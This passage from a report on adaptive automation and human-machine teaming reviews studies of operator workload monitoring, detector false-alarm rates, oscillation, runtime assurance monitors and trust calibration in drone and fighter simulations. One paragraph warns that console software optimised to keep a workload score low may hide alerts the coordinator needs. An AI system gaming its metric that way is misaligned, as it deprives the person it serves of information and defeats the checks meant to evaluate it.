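The results for individual measures are less encouraging. *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment* (St. John, Kobus and colleagues) reports that most measures worked for some participants but not others. Two that worked for everyone used mouse clicks and mouse pressure. People click more when they have more aircraft to deal with, so a click count may measure how much work is on the screen, which the software already tracks. The three measures of arousal, based on heartbeats and skin conductance, detected none of the changes. The researchers suggest that the task wasn't stressful enough, because mistakes had no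 serious consequences.

Nothing in this experiment adapted to the participants, so it provides no evidence for the tenfold improvement. FlightGlobal later reported a much smaller goal for the fourth phase of a related DARPA programme. Lockheed Martin planned to demonstrate an interface that would let operators launch and track 25% more drones at once without making more errors.

### Whether adaptation beats the alternatives

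To show that adaptation helps, an experiment has to separate the effect of responding to the operator from the effect of extra automation or a change of activity. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, did this with 36 people. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones. Software switched the joystick task between manual and automatic according to an index of engagement calculated from their EEG:

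engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta),

where the terms are the strength of the signal at 13 to 22, 8 to 13 and 4 to 8 hertz. Every two seconds, the software averaged the index over the last 20 seconds and compared it with the person's own baseline.

Twelve people used this adaptive system. Another 12 each received the exact sequence of switches that one person in the first group had produced, and the last 12 received a similar number of switches at random times.

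| Average result | Adaptive | Another person's switches | Random switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

The adaptive group did better even though all three groups had similar amounts of switching. Each person completed one trial in which the software counteracted changes in engagement, returning the task to the person when engagement fell, and one in which it reinforced them. The advantage came from the counteracting trial. This is good evidence that matching the switches to the person's own state caused the advantage. But no group had the task permanently automatic or manual, and badly timed switches may have harmed the other two groups. The experiment therefore can't show whether adaptation is better than a sensible fixed design.

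Some simulator studies compare adaptive automation with a fixed design. In one experiment with uncrewed vehicles, automation that came on when operators' detection of changes fell below a threshold improved detection and reduced workload more than automation that was always on. Because the trigger was based on performance, it needed no body sensors. *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007) found that physiologically triggered help also significantly improved performance in a complex aviation task. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) cites a comparison in which heart-rate triggers reallocated tasks more often than performance triggers, with benefits that differed between tasks.

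Recent experiments with robots are mostly favourable. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area while they classified objects. Teams explored significantly more with a learned policy for requesting help than with a fixed threshold or no alerts, and people reported less workload. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) had 20 people work in pairs with a nursing robot. Choosing adaptively which of the two should deal with each failure saved time and resolved more failures before their deadlines, compared with choosing at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, and a fixed rule such as "whoever is free" would have been a better test.

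*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), in which people controlled a two-armed robot remotely, had mixed results. On the first task, people without assistance reported less mental and physical workload than those with either fixed or adaptive assistance. However, adaptive assistance caused less negative feeling than fixed assistance. The trials were too short for the software to adjust fully to each person, so adaptive assistance might do better with longer use.

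More automation can also slow people down when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. Their workload was lower, but not significantly. For the rescue team, 12 seconds would be most of the time between the drone's warning and the collapse of the floor. Testers should therefore include cases in which adaptive help fails just after it switches on.

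### When most alarms are false

Overload is usually rare, so an overload detector has the same problem with false alarms as the drone's check for unfamiliar images. Suppose the coordinator is overloaded 5% of the time. A detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of overloaded moments, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 checks, 50 fall in overloaded moments and produce 45 correct alarms. The other 950 produce 95 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

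45 / (45 + 95) = 32%.

Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms to 9.5 and increases the share of alarms that are correct to 83%. Raising the sensitivity to 99% instead would increase that share only to 34%. A developer who wants trustworthy alarms should therefore reduce false alarms first.

In a busier part of the mission, more of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If the coordinator is overloaded 20% of the time, 69% of the alarms are correct at the original 90% specificity. Testers should report this percentage separately for quiet and busy periods.

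The number of alarms per hour also matters to the person receiving them. With a check every ten seconds, the 90% detector would give about 34 false alarms an hour. Software can reduce that number by waiting for two alarms in a row before alerting anyone. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 10% of normal checks to 1% and lower sensitivity to 81%. In practice it would help much less, because a coordinator who has just climbed the stairs will still have a fast pulse at the next check.

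Whether a 32% success rate is good enough depends on the response. With about two false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile only if it does at least twice as much good when she is overloaded as harm when she isn't. Moving minor alerts to a list that she can still open may meet that condition, but taking the robot away from her probably won't. Even if the detector were perfect, the response might not help, and Vogl, who works at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, argues that developers have to demonstrate separately that it does.

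### Oscillation and other side effects

In Prinzel's experiment, the version that counteracted changes in engagement switched the task about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. That was tolerable with a joystick and a circle, but a coordinator who gained or lost control of a robot that often would struggle to complete a command.

Oscillation happens because effective help lowers the workload that triggered it. The robot takes over a task, the coordinator's workload falls, the software gives the task back, and her workload rises again. Delay makes this worse because a 20-second average still contains readings from before the last switch, so the software may act on a problem it has already solved. One remedy is to use separate limits, for example starting help when a workload score passes 80 and stopping only when it falls below 50. A minimum period between switches also reduces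 oscillation. Vogl recommends defining in advance the conditions for starting, continuing, withdrawing and overriding each adaptation.

A loop can also fail slowly. If the software keeps updating the coordinator's baseline during a long shift, the baseline may gradually come to include her exhaustion, and the monitor will stop detecting it. Fixing the baseline at the start of the shift avoids this, but then the software can't adjust it for legitimate changes, such as a hotter room.

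Changes the software makes on its own can leave a person unsure what the machine will do next. *Affective Shared Autonomy* notes that people may work against an active assistant if they don't notice that control has shifted. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, participants judged when to step in mainly by watching whether the robot slowed down, stopped or went back over explored ground. If the software slows the robot for some other reason, that cue becomes unreliable. The console should show every shift in control, and testers should pause some exercises just after a shift to ask the coordinator which decisions are now hers.

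A measure can also stop being useful once the software is optimised to improve it. If developers train the console to keep the coordinator's workload score below 50, the easiest way to do that may be to hide alerts, including ones she needs. People can learn to influence the loop too. If slow replies bring help, a coordinator who wants a rest has a reason to reply slowly. Testers should therefore judge the loop by results it isn't optimised for, such as survivors missed and errors caught, and not by the number of adaptations it makes. Vogl points out that too many adaptations can add to a person's monitoring work, while too few can mean missed chances to prevent trouble.

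### Who decides that a person is unfit

The hardest case is when a monitor indicates that the coordinator is unfit to stay in charge. Incapacity is rarer than overload. If it is present 1% of the time, slightly more than half of the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be false, so software that removed the coordinator on an alarm alone would, more often than not, remove someone who was fit to lead.

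Vogl proposes that designers set limits before the mission on what the machine may do, and that a confident estimate should never extend those limits. In his hypothetical example, a pilot is flying an instrument approach. Her physiological readings are raised, but she is flying accurately and answering the radio promptly, so the system does nothing. Later, her gaze narrows, her replies slow down and her course begins to wander. The system may then offer help that she can reverse, but it may not take the controls. It doesn't have to determine whether she is tired or stressed, because it can forecast the course error directly. Vogl presents this as a conceptual framework that still needs testing.

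He also distinguishes a forecast of low risk from having no forecast. If the coordinator's headset slips, the software has no usable data on her state, and it should alert her or switch to a fallback that testers have approved. If it treated a missing forecast as low risk, it would leave her without help when the sensors had failed.

For the rescue team, a reasonable rule is to let the console rearrange alerts on its own, let it suggest a handover to the coordinator, and leave any decision to relieve her to the incident commander. When there is no time for this, the machine can respond to the danger without assessing the person's state, as Auto-GCAS does in the F-16. For example, a robot one metre from a hole should stop regardless of the coordinator's condition.

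### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense covers in section 5.5.2 of its guidebook, is a way to respond to the danger. A deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software monitors the system's behaviour and can guide it into a safe condition. The wrapper checks whether the robot is about to break a limit, not why it chose a route, so it can monitor a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow.

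A simple monitor for the hole might use the robot's speed v, the delay t before it brakes and its deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a).

The robot needs 1.3 metres to stop if it is moving at 1 metre per second, starts braking after a delay of 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared. If its map may be wrong by half a metre, the monitor has to intervene 1.8 metres from the marked edge. Engineers can check a rule like this far more thoroughly than they can check a planner or an estimate of the coordinator's workload.

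The guidebook recommends the method for testing as well as for operations, because testers can try riskier behaviour when a reliable backup is ready to recover the vehicle. It also notes that the monitor adds complexity, uses computing time and needs its own verification. The greatest difficulty is defining the boundary of safe behaviour when many conditions affect it at once, and checking that boundary in real time.

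The monitor's protection also depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. In the corridor failure, a monitor that barred the robot from any floor the drone had classed as unsafe would have prevented the loss, despite the coordinator's order to continue. If the drone had been wrong about the floor, the same monitor would have kept the robot from reaching a survivor. The designers could let the coordinator override the monitor, but only by confirming a message that names the danger.

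Runtime assurance can't replace cognitive instrumentation, because much can go wrong while the machine stays within its safety limits. For example, a robot can drive carefully to the wrong survivor. And if the monitor intervenes twenty times a day, the test team needs the decision log to find out why.

### Search drones and combat aircraft

Some developers want displays to adapt to an operator's trust, for example by showing more of the machine's reasoning when the operator relies on the machine too much. Despite its title, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) did not test this idea. The experiment collected trust ratings in real time, but nothing in it adapted to trust.

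In one study, 28 people directed four or eight simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. Software recommended flight paths whose quality alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants rejected more good recommendations in missions that began with poor ones. Their trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with their performance. One reason may be that they checked 81% of the sets of recommendations before deciding, which would have limited the damage from misplaced trust. The ratings would also be hard to use in a live system, because participants often ignored the on-screen request for a rating until a researcher reminded them.

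*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used the same measure in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience used a cockpit tablet to direct four simulated uncrewed combat aircraft against air defences. The tablet gave a confidence score for whether each radar signal came from a real target or a decoy. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the scores were accurate or started out accurate, and 2.4 in the others.

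The live trust ratings again had no significant relationship with performance, although the paper's discussion describes them as related. Trust ratings from a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with correct target identification, at 0.41. Accurate scores would have raised both trust and performance, so the correlation doesn't show that trust improved performance.

The wrist sensors lost data because the simulator's metal shell interfered with their wireless connection and the experimenters made mistakes, so only pilots' heart rates could be analysed. Heart rates differed around moments when pilots learned whether they had been right, but only by about 7% of the normal variation. That signal is too small for a display to adapt to an individual pilot's trust, and Scielzo and Lin leave adaptive displays to future research. They also note that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme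 assessed pilots' trust from eye tracking and from how they used the interface to the AI pilot.

Public accounts of work with real aircraft give less detail. Airforce Technology reported a demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in which a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, a drone standing in for a future combat aircraft. The report gives the length of the flight (3.5 hours) and names the software and data links, but it includes no measurement of the pilot's workload, awareness or trust, and no count of commands the drone misunderstood or carried out late. It is therefore evidence that the connection worked, but not that a pilot could direct the drone while flying a fighter. The Air Force plans further flights with the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, two aircraft designed for this role.
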